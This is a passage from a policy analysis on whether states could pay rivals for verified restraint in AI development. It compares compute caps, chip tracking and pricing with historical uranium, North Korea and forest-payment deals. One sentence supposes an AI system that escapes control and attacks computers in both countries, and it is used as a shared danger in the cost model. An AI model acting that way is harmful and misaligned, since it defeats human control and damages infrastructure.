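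Russia's creditors were another danger. Noga, a Swiss trading company with a claim against the Russian government, was trying to seize Russian property abroad. In 2000 President Bill Clinton used emergency powers to protect the uranium payments from such creditors. Payers rarely do this for a recipient, but Clinton did so because Russia might have stopped diluting uranium if it lost the payments.

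### Why it helped that the fuel was worth buying

The 1993 agreement with Russia made all American obligations subject to the availability of government funds, so Congress could have ended the payments in any year by leaving them out of the budget. But the fuel bought under it provided about a tenth of America's electricity, and electricity customers paid for most of the programme through their power bills. The agreement also let Russia look for a private American company to finance the work if the government ran short of money. Norway's payments for forests, by contrast, came entirely from its budget.

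The uranium's commercial value caused problems. USEC also sold enriched uranium from its own plant, so it competed with Russia and had reason to push the price down. American uranium miners and processors disliked the imports, and the government had to report to Congress every year on how the deal was affecting their industry.

The uranium agreement can be compared with the plutonium agreement of 2000, in which the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. Fuel made from plutonium costs more than ordinary fuel, so nobody wanted to buy it, and both programmes depended on government money. The American plant ran billions of dollars over budget, and Russia suspended the agreement in 2016, when relations were much worse for other reasons too. The last shipment under the uranium agreement left St Petersburg in November 2013 (*Uranium Shipment Signals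 End of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Deal*, The Moscow Times, 2013). By then Russia had earned about 17 billion dollars, and neither government had used its right to leave on 12 months' notice.

### Oil and reactors for a freeze

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut down its small reactor at Yongbyon and its plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and stopped work on two larger reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site to confirm the freeze. They also monitored about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for roughly five bombs.

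The United States promised to arrange 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year, to replace the energy that the frozen reactors would have produced. It also promised to organise a group of countries to build two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003. North Korea had to let inspectors investigate its past plutonium production before it received the main nuclear components for these reactors, but it did not have to finish dismantling its old plants until both new reactors were complete.

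The oil came late. Congress disliked the agreement and seldom provided enough money, so the consortium that bought the oil went into debt and shipments bunched up at the end of the year or after it. In 1998 North Korea threatened to resume work at Yongbyon. The reactors fell much further behind. South Korea and Japan, which were paying for most of the 4.6 billion dollars, took years to settle their shares. Work was delayed further when a North Korean submarine came ashore in South Korea in 1996 and again when North Korea fired a missile over Japan in 1998. Builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactor foundations until August 2002.

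By then American intelligence agencies had concluded that North Korea was secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. American officials confronted North Korea in October and said it had admitted the programme. North Korea later denied admitting it. The consortium stopped the oil from December. North Korea removed the inspectors' seals and cameras, expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It reprocessed the fuel rods and tested its first bomb in 2006.

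Inspectors had confirmed the plutonium freeze for eight years, but the oil stopped because of a uranium programme they had not been monitoring. Defenders of the decision argue that by secretly pursuing another route to a bomb, North Korea had violated the purpose of the deal and an earlier pledge with South Korea that the framework reaffirmed. Critics answer that the uranium programme was years from producing a weapon, while the frozen fuel rods could supply several within months, so the United States gave up a working freeze to punish a more distant danger. The critics were right that a plutonium bomb would come first. But if the United States had kept paying, North Korea would have learned that it could be paid to freeze one programme while building another.

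The form of the payment also made a collapse more likely. Oil was useful to North Korea as soon as it arrived, but the United States spent only about 400 million dollars on it in eight years. Most of the promised value was in the reactors, which were worth nothing until they produced electricity. The consortium had spent about 1.5 billion dollars on them when it abandoned them in 2006, still under construction.

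### What the forest deals lacked

The largest instalment Iran received was 13 percent of the total, and Russia could stop after any shipment. Norway's payments were not large either, but each covered a whole year of restraint and arrived long after it, so a forest country that doubted Norway would pay had already done a year or more of work without payment.

In the earlier example, restraint costs the recipient 60 a year and is worth 100 to the payer, and no price works if the yearly discount factor is 0.5. Splitting the payment alone didn't help, but dividing both the restraint and the payment into months does. Each month of restraint costs 5 and is worth 8.33, and the monthly discount factor is the twelfth root of 0.5, or 0.944. The payer can be trusted to pay up to 0.944 × 8.33 = 7.87 a month, or 94 a year, so any yearly price between 60 and 94 works. This assumes that the risk of a break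 is spread evenly over the year and that somebody can measure the result every month.

Brazil's satellite deforestation alerts are frequent enough for a donor to pay part of the money based on them, then settle the difference after the more accurate annual survey. Iran was paid in a similar way, receiving most of its money on scheduled dates and the last instalment after a full check.

The cash paid to Iran and the dollars paid to Russia kept their value whatever the payer did next. Payments for protecting forests were less secure. Norway, for example, withheld 40 million dollars that Guyana had already earned.

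The hardest feature of these agreements to copy is a permanent result. A released hostage is home, and uranium used in an American reactor can't return to a Russian warhead. Forest protection is more like North Korea's freeze, which the country could undo by cutting seals. Payments for forest protection also have no natural end. Russia sold each tonne of uranium once, and the agreement ended when it had delivered 500 tonnes, but a donor has to keep paying for the same hectare.

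Donors could pay for steps that take longer to undo, such as cancelling a plantation licence or granting Indigenous communities title to their land. To reverse these steps, a later government would have to issue a new licence or fight the owners in court. But the donor would then be paying for a milestone, and would have to check separately whether the trees were still there.

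## What kinds of restraint in AI could be verified and priced?

No state has publicly paid another to hold back in AI. Two states that wanted to try would need a result to measure, a baseline, a price and a verifier, as Norway and its forest partners did.

Most proposals start with computing power, or "compute". Companies train AI models by running huge numbers of calculations, measured in floating-point operations, on specialised chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons to regulate compute rather than data or algorithms: training needs large, power-hungry sites that others can detect, sellers can refuse to supply the chips, and engineers can count the operations.

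### Five things a payer could measure

The size of a training run is the nearest equivalent to an area of cleared forest. The European Union already places extra duties on developers who use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model. The largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, fifty times the EU threshold, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

Regulators rely on developers to report such figures accurately. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check them. A limit on the size of a single training run would also miss a lot of activity, because final training runs account for a minority of what developers spend on computing for research, according to a March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. States could limit the research itself as well, and *Verifying Restrictions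 on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how they could check such limits.

Chips are easier to count than the operations they perform. One company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three make the fast memory they need, and one makes the machines needed to print their circuits (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). An inspector could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. Chips already in use are harder to follow. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to their owners but had located the sites of only 15 percent.

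The United States may soon require chip tracking for its own reasons. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee passed a bill in 2026 that would require exporters to track the location of advanced chips, and that senators added a version of it to their annual defence bill.

Electricity use is the easiest thing to meter. A large training run draws a lot of power for weeks or months, and its supply lines and cooling equipment are easy to spot. But Ansari notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study measures how often they would cause false alarms.

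A payer could also reward a developer's government for keeping a model off the market. Everybody can see a public release on the day it happens, but to pay for a model being withheld, the payer would first have to know that it existed and what it could do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that testing public products would not reveal private uses, such as cyber attacks or unsafe research inside the company.

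Finally, states could pay for security measures, such as tighter control over who can copy a trained model. Baker and colleagues say their methods don't necessarily cover a company's general cybersecurity, though staff could report whether colleagues follow the agreed practices. Detailed evidence about a company's defences would help a thief, so the payer would probably have to accept an auditor's certificate instead. Like the EU's recovery milestones, the certificate would show that the company had taken a step but not whether it worked.

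| Measure | What outsiders can see | What needs inspection | What may stay unseen | Possible unit of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Little beyond the developer's own statements | Records of the computing jobs | Runs at undeclared sites | A year without a run above the limit |
| Number and location of chips | Sales, and most owners | Serial numbers, seals and use | Some chips sold before tracking began | A chip switched off for a month |
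| Data-centre power | Buildings, cooling and power equipment | Meter readings | What the chips are computing | A megawatt not used |
| Release of a model | Public release | Whether the model exists and what it can do | Private use | A month of delay |
| Security measures | Almost nothing | Procedures, equipment and interviews | Whether the defences would hold | The cost of the measure |

### What can a rival see from outside?

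Data centres have no public survey like INPE's annual survey of the Amazon. The closest substitute comes from a private organisation, Epoch AI, whose *Methodology* explains how analysts find sites through news reports, building permits and satellite images, then recognise them by their cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations. They estimate a site's power by counting its cooling fans and infer its computing capacity from the chips the owner probably bought.

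On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its list covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. A payer relying on the list wouldn't know whether it covered a third of the total or three-quarters.

The estimates for single sites are rough too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, with a capacity equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. About 80 percent of Epoch AI's power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which here means between 121 and 238 megawatts. If Huawei took a fifth of the chips out of service, an outsider probably couldn't tell. By comparison, INPE's corrections to its estimates amount to a few percent.

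Images can show the clearing that a forest payment is meant to prevent, but even perfect images of a data centre would show only its computing capacity. A site training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions, and Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a site.

A rival would therefore have to disclose far more than Brazil, whose maps of felled trees reveal no comparable secrets. Baker and colleagues divide the declarations into two groups. The first covers who owns large groups of AI chips and where they are. States might accept this, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The second covers what the chips did, including the training data, the code and the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model.

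### How could an inspector check without learning the secrets?

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a method that would keep the disclosures confidential. It relies on a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from a set of data. The code reveals nothing about the data, but the owner can't later substitute different data without the mismatch showing. The check would work like this:

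1. Equipment in the rival's data centre produces a commitment for each computing job and passes it to the inspectors.
2. The rival later sends the full data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
3. The neutral centre confirms that the data match the earlier commitments.
4. It runs the agreed tests and releases only the result, such as whether a training run stayed under the limit.

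The neutral centre would have a harder job than Algeria had with the hostages, because both states would have to trust that its machines had no hidden way to copy or falsify data.

This method checks the jobs a rival declares. Baker and colleagues list four things a verifier has to establish: that the declared jobs took place as described, that they followed the rules, that the declared data centres ran no other large jobs, and that there are no large undeclared data centres. They consider a scheme only as strong as the weakest of these four checks.

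Inspectors could look for undeclared jobs by comparing the declared work with the total the chips could have done. For example, 1,000 chips could do 30,000 chip-days of work in 30 days. If power readings suggest that the chips were busy for 27,000 of those chip-days and the declared jobs explain 26,500, the rival has to account for the other 500. Every measurement has a margin of error, so this works better for large jobs than for small ones. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. A planned American export rule would apply to data centres with the equivalent of only about 750 H100 chips, according to UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*. Verifying a limit that low would require much better tools.

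Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chipmakers track every new AI chip from the factory and that inspectors rerun declared training jobs. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues proposed combining inspections with satellite images, whistleblowers and financial intelligence. Scher and Thiergart later listed up to a hundred measures. Koopmanschap and Barten, who describe this work, compared eight proposals and found that most of the effort goes into watching known data centres and less into finding hidden ones.

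### How ready are the checks?

| Proposal | Usable now or soon | Not yet usable |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence | Monitoring through chips or attached devices, which states could probably get around until the technology improves substantially |
| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool AI resources | Rules on computing in data centres, which they expect to be verifiable after five years of serious effort |
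| Ansari | Cloud companies' billing records and rough power monitoring | Counters built into chips, which need 18 months to 4 years of development and about 4 more years to spread |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Tracking new chips and controlling known data centres | Finding hidden sites, which becomes impractical as the limit falls |

Ansari's figures, which come from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues, add up to 5.5 to 8 years. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic because their plan doesn't depend on new chips. Inspectors could attach separate devices to the network connecting existing chips, and a focused effort might build and install them in as little as several months. Koopmanschap and Barten are the most confident about known sites, but they assess only whether the methods are technically possible, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

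Practical work is still small in scale. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, describes its own pilot, which reruns computing jobs on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo sells hardware engineering, so it has reason to present the field as promising. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing methods on servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes its results, including the failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic where a whole cluster connects to the outside world, so inspectors wouldn't have to open each machine. The proposal doesn't address undeclared data centres.

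Governments have asked for less than researchers are offering. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in September 2026 and kept export controls on chips out of the talks. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that the system was not yet working and that the two countries planned to discuss ways of sharing tests for advanced AI.

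Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement is also a poor candidate for payment, since Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI weapons to be only partly verifiable even after five years of work.

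Researchers from China and Western countries are working together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares checks based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. It concludes that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing before both countries could accept them.

### Why a ten-year average fails

Suppose the two states solve the measurement problem and copy Brazil's baseline, the average of the previous ten years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. For simplicity, assume that a state's largest training run last year used 100 units of compute and that each earlier year's largest run was a fifth the size of the following year's.

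Starting with the most recent, the state's last ten runs used 100, 20, 4, 0.8 and so on, about 125 units in total, so the baseline is their average, 12.5. Without a deal, the state would train a run of 500 units this year. If it freezes its runs at 100 instead, it gives up four-fifths of what it had planned but earns nothing, because 100 is still eight times the baseline. It would be paid only if it trained with less than 12.5 units, a fortieth of its plan.

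| Year of the freeze | Run without a deal | Ten-year average | Reduction credited under the average | Reduction credited if the baseline follows the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 12.5 | None | 400 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 22.5 | None | 2,400 |
| 3 | 12,500 | 32.5 | None | 12,400 |

A state that froze its runs for good would never be paid, because the average rises towards 100 as the frozen years replace the older ones but can never pass 100.

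A past average suited Brazil as a baseline because forest clearing there had been high and was falling. Even in Guyana, where clearing rose, the amount cleared in the worst year was only about four times the average for the two decades before the deal. Training compute grows more than fourfold in a single year.

Projecting the trend forward, as in the last column, would address this, but at a fixed price per unit the state would earn 31 times as much in the third year as in the first for doing the same thing. The result also depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI's 90 percent range is fourfold to sixfold a year, which puts the third-year run without a deal anywhere from 6,400 to 21,600 units.

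The trend can't continue indefinitely either. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. If both rates held, the largest run would double its share of the available chips every year. Eventually, payments measured against a projected baseline would reward a state for not doing something it couldn't have done.

### What would a fixed ceiling do instead?

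With a ceiling, the payer offers a fixed sum for each year in which the state trains nothing larger than, say, 100 units. Like Guyana's ceiling on clearing, this needs no forecast, and the inspectors only have to determine whether the state exceeded the ceiling.

But in AI the same ceiling becomes more restrictive every year. On the trend above, it limits the state to a fifth of its planned run in the first year, a twenty-fifth in the second and a hundred-and-twenty-fifth in the third. A fee that covers the cost of restraint in the first year is unlikely to cover it in the third. The parties would have to agree on a rising fee in advance or renegotiate often, and each renegotiation would give either side a chance to leave.

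Better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same compute, so a payer might want to lower the compute ceiling at the same time as the recipient asks for more money or a higher ceiling. Baker and colleagues doubt that a limit tied to a specific amount of compute can work indefinitely, and suggest using verification to oversee the most advanced models while states prepare defences.

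### What would an idle chip cost?

The payer could instead pay for each chip that its owner switches off. The baseline is then zero idle chips, which requires no forecast. Inspectors can also check that a chip is off more easily than they can find out what a running chip is computing. In Koopmanschap and Barten's fallback, the operator powers down hardware when inspectors can't establish what it is doing, and the inspectors keep checking that it stays off. Inspectors could report every month, which would allow monthly payments.

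The price can start from the cost of the equipment. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 6.4 billion dollars. If Huawei expects to use the equipment for five years, leaving it idle for one year wastes about 1.3 billion dollars, or roughly 16,000 dollars per H100-equivalent. That total is more than Norway promised Indonesia for their entire original partnership, and it excludes whatever Huawei would have earned from the computing.

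The price per unit of computing power would fall over time. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 percent more performance each year, so the same computing power costs about a third less to replace a year later. But the world's supply is growing so fast that a payer keeping a constant share of new computing power idle would need to idle 2.5 times as many units each year as the year before. Its bill would grow by about 68 percent a year, reaching about thirteen times its original size after five years.

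Paying per idle chip also has the same weakness as paying per hectare of standing forest, because some of the money would go to chips that nobody planned to use. An owner might keep old chips that it would otherwise have scrapped. The payer could reduce this waste by accepting only recent chips and paying by computing power rather than per chip.

A larger gap is that verifying that some chips are idle doesn't show how the state is using its others. A state could switch off 10,000 chips and train a bigger model on another 100,000. The payer would need either to know the state's total, which requires the ownership declarations, or to combine the payment with a ceiling, which requires inspectors to examine the computing itself. The owner could also break the seals and turn the power back on, as with North Korea's frozen reactor.

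## Would payment persuade a state to hold back in AI?

Nobody seems to have published a plan for one state to pay another for verified restraint in AI, as Norway paid Brazil for limiting deforestation. The closest is a scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), but there the state that holds back may also provide the benefits. An American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work. China fears that the United States will use it to develop far more powerful AI, and threatens war. In exchange for peace, the United States agrees to slow down and let China verify that it has, and it might also give China the previous generation of American models or a share of American growth.

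Norway was richer than the countries it paid to protect their forests. In AI, the states with the most development to give up are also the richest, so it is hard to think of a payer that could afford to compensate them.

### Benefits for states that accept limits

Most proposals offer something to states that are behind. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Claire Dennis and colleagues write that leading states could share inputs such as computing power, access to finished AI systems, or some of the money that AI earns. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites their work in arguing that such sharing could persuade states that are behind to join an agreement. Leading states might also want to share, because sharing could give them more of the world market.

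In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits with other countries, and use chip controls to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. He modeled the proposal on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

Other plans rely more on exclusion. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body to certify that states meet agreed standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let only its members own or run chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the countries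 controlling the chip supply could refuse to sell to a "compute haven", a country that hosts data centres without regulating them.

These plans have no measured quantity and no price. A state earns the benefits by joining and keeps them by staying in, which is closer to the European Union's payments for milestones than to Norway's payments per tonne. This avoids having to forecast how much AI a state would otherwise have developed. But a state earns nothing extra for holding back more than the rules require.

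### What the United States asks for its chips

The United States already attaches conditions to chip exports, but it has mostly asked for things other than restraint in developing AI. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on close allies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In May, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule, and it negotiated with countries one at a time.

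Under the 2025 deal between the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), each side was to match the other's contributions dollar for dollar, and only approved American operators could run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. G42, the UAE's main AI company, would later get a fifth of the chips. That November, the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi company. Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported that both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Of all the American terms, these requirements come closest to payment for verified conduct, because a company that stopped reporting could lose its next shipment.

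In March 2026 Alper and Nellis of Reuters reported a plan under which countries wanting 200,000 chips or more might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. Eight days later the department withdrew a draft rule on chip permits, probably the same one, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

The UAE did better in July. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reported that G42 could buy chips freely for at least nine months, after the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran. The UAE was paid after the fact, but for military help and without a formula agreed in advance. Its national security adviser had also paid $500 million for a stake in a Trump family cryptocurrency company. The White House denies any conflict of interest, but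 outsiders can't tell what the chips were payment for because no terms were published.

On 19 November 2026 a new rule formally cancelled the Biden rule and began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. Such chips going to the UAE also need licences again, except for approved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). G42 may therefore have kept its reward.

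In all of these cases the buyer pays for the chips, and the United States gives permission, which costs it little. The UAE has also promised to invest more than a trillion dollars in the United States, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. So money flows from the state that accepts the conditions to the state that sets them, the reverse of Norway's payments.

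### What would the price have to be?

A payment in arrears can work only if c ≤ p ≤ δb, where c is the recipient's cost of restraint, p the price, b the payer's gain and δ the discount factor. Brazil's cost of restraint may have been close to zero.

The sums at stake in AI are enormous. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. At that rate, they spend in a little over a day the $2.25 billion that Norway promised Brazil, Guyana and Indonesia combined.

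A company that doesn't build a data centre keeps the money it would have spent, so what it loses is the return on that money. If the return is 10 percent a year, putting off that investment for one year costs about 72 billion dollars. An estimate based on revenue is lower. Reuters and Axios, citing unnamed sources in August and September 2026, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above 65 billion dollars and OpenAI's near 70 billion. If a limit cost the two companies a tenth of that, they would lose over 13 billion a year, more than 100 times the roughly 110 million that Norway was paying Brazil annually before 2016. Neither estimate includes the military value of being ahead.

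A high cost doesn't rule out a deal if the payer gains even more. Between rivals that is doubtful, because much of what one loses by holding back is an advantage that the other gains. Call that advantage a. Restraint may also reduce a danger that both face, such as an AI system that escapes control and attacks computers in both countries. Call the reduction s for each side. Then c = a − s and b = a + s. With a at 50 and δ at 0.8:

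| Reduction in shared danger (s) | Cost to the recipient (c) | Most the payer can be trusted to pay (δb) | Prices that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | None |
| 5 | 45 | 44 | None |
| 10 | 40 | 48 | 40 to 48 |
| 30 | 20 | 64 | 20 to 64 |
| 50 | 0 | 80 | The recipient would hold back unpaid |

If the contest is only about advantage, c equals b and no price works for any δ below 1. A deal becomes possible when s reaches a(1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is a ninth of the advantage here. Once s is as large as a, the recipient loses nothing by holding back and needs no payment, so money helps only when s is between those two values.

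US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that thinks its lead keeps it safe will see restraint as giving up security as well as the other benefits of more advanced AI.

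### A rival, a latecomer and a landlord

The table describes a leading rival, which is the hardest state to pay. A state with a small AI programme would cost far less, but its restraint may be worth little, since its models lag behind those that companies elsewhere already sell. Whether to pay such a state depends on how the payer sees the risk. The draft treaty on superintelligence treats a single superintelligence, built by any state outside the agreement, as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, b is large even for a small country if it could build one, but a payer who doubts that it could would see no benefit in paying.

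Many states that host data centres have no frontier model of their own to stop training. A payer instead wants them not to rent chips to its rival, or to anyone training a forbidden model. The November rule targets such rentals. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips would supply. If the data centre won't explain how it checks its customers, officials presume that the exporter knows.

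A payment of the size Norway made to Guyana could cover the cost of a host's restraint. The Huawei site in Inner Mongolia implies a capital cost of about 16,000 dollars a year for each H100-equivalent, so 750 of them cost 12 million dollars a year and 10,000 cost 160 million. Norway's early payments to Guyana were 30 and 40 million dollars. The rent a host gives up would be somewhat higher than the capital cost, but of the same order of magnitude.

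The United States chose to threaten hosts instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A threat is cheaper than a payment while the United States controls the best chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington research organisation, warned that China's investment could eventually create a supply chain outside American control, and that partners worried about relying on the United States might turn to it. If that happens, payment may look like better value.

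### Five objections

Payment could finance the work it is meant to stop. A recipient might cut its training runs and spend the money on engineers, chip factories or better algorithms, ready for the day the deal ends. The payer could restrict the spending, as the United States did when it allowed Iran to use 6 billion dollars of oil money only for food and medicine. But a government that would have bought the medicine anyway can then spend its own money on AI. Keeping the price close to c would work better, because the recipient would end up hardly richer than if it had carried on. This weakens the objection for a host, which mainly loses rent, but the objection stays strong for a rival whose loss is strategic, because the rival could use the cash to regain some of the advantage it gave up.

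A second worry is that states will start programmes to be paid to stop. Similarly, in Harstad's model of the forest market, the owner gains by making clearing more profitable. The payer can limit this by paying only the cost of the equipment. A state that built a site like Huawei's for 6.4 billion dollars and collected 1.3 billion a year for leaving it idle would recover its outlay in about five years and earn nothing on it. If the payments also covered lost profits, states could make money by building data centres and leaving them idle. The payer could also refuse to pay for chips installed after talks began, but then it would have nothing to offer latecomers that have yet to do most of their building.

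The third objection seems the most serious. An AI developer that cheats for a year might gain a lasting lead, whereas a forest country gains only a year of timber and farmland. In the forest example, with a cost of 60, a price of 70 and δ at 0.8, keeping the deal is worth 10 a year to the recipient, or 50 in all. If one breach brings a lasting advantage worth more than 50 on top of the usual gain, the recipient does better by cheating. Raising the price to 80, the most that the payer can be trusted to pay, lifts that threshold only to 100. No realistic price would outweigh a lead that permanently decided the contest.

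Any reply to this objection depends on fast detection. If inspectors report monthly, a state that cheats gains a month's lead, and the payer can then resume its own work at once. Present methods are better at detecting work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, so detection may be too slow. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a more drastic remedy from earlier proposals, in which the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. A state that cheated would then lose its computing power instead of a later payment. Few governments would give a rival that power, since the rival could also use it in an unrelated dispute.

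Governments also change their minds, with or without an election. American terms for chip buyers have changed repeatedly since January 2025, including twice for the UAE in the second half of 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Donald Trump told Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He meant it as reassurance, but he must leave office in January 2029. If a one-in-three chance each year that the deal will end lowers δ to 0.6, then for any price to work in the rivals' example, the reduction in shared danger has to be at least a quarter of the advantage, instead of a ninth. Shorter periods help with this too, because each side risks only a month's losses if the other leaves, but they don't stop a government that expects the deal to end from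 using the time to prepare.

Finally, companies do most of the work on AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) answers that the American government buys AI from them and may become more closely involved with them, citing military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of 200 million dollars. The awards show the government's interest in the technology but give it little control, since 200 million dollars is about 0.3 percent of OpenAI's reported yearly revenue. A better answer is that governments can regulate companies. The November chip rule binds every exporter of the chips it covers, and the same kind of law could limit training runs.

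The government would receive the payment while the companies bore the cost of holding back, as in Guyana, where the miners were not paid. It would have to pass the money on to the companies or impose the limit against their wishes. Imposing the limit is easier where companies depend on the state, so a promise from China may be more credible on this point than one from the United States.

### Paying with access instead of money

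Payment in kind can work where cash can't, because it may be worth more to the recipient than it costs the payer. In the forest example, no cash price works when δ is 0.5, because restraint costs the recipient 60 and the payer can be trusted to pay at most 50. But if the payer provides access to an AI model, and that access is worth 60 to the recipient and costs the payer only 20, the payer would save only 20 by defaulting, which is below the limit of 50.

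A provider can also cut off access to a model the same day, so neither side ever owes the other much. A chip seller can refuse the next order but can't easily recover chips it has already delivered. G42's nine months of buying freely could leave it with years of computing power, whatever the United States decides afterwards. A payer that rents out chips in its own data centres can still cut off access, and it can see who the customer is.

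Computing power is an odd reward for restraint in AI because the recipient promised not to use it. It makes sense only if the payer can see what the recipient runs on it, or if the payer offers older models, as in the scenario where China gets the previous generation. Older models are a weaker reward, and they lose value as rivals and open models catch up.

The recipient also has to trust that the supply will continue. China can buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence, but Bessent says it has ordered few while it builds its own industry, and that it is probably many years behind. He has reason to play down Chinese progress, but the low orders are consistent with a government that would rather have worse chips than depend on a supplier that could cut it off. Each time the United States tightens its rules, access to its chips becomes less valuable as an offer.

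### Two rivals holding back without money

Two rivals could also both hold back without paying each other. In the earlier example, with a at 50, s at 10 and δ at 0.8, neither gains on the other if both hold back, and each benefits by 20 from the reduced danger. A state that cheats gets 60 that year instead of 20, because it takes the advantage while the other still holds back. It gains 40 once but loses 20 in every later year, a loss worth 80 today, so both keep the agreement.

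In general, mutual restraint works when s is at least a(1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is also the condition for a payment to work. Two evenly matched rivals therefore gain nothing from payment that they couldn't get from mutual restraint, which removes twice as much danger but requires each to inspect the other. Payment becomes useful when the rivals are unequal, for example when one has little to stop and so can't offer restraint in return.

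*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) doubts that either would hold, arguing that states will break treaties unless someone threatens force. In the example, a threat works like a larger penalty for cheating and could support a deal at a lower δ. But the threat adds a new danger, and the state making it has to be willing to carry it out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that channelling AI development may be more feasible than restricting it. Each state would have reason to give away solutions to the AI control problem, because a rival's accident could harm everyone.

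The United States and China have not agreed to any limits on AI. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng chaired a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. During Xi's state visit later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's announcement uses the term "artificial intelligence".

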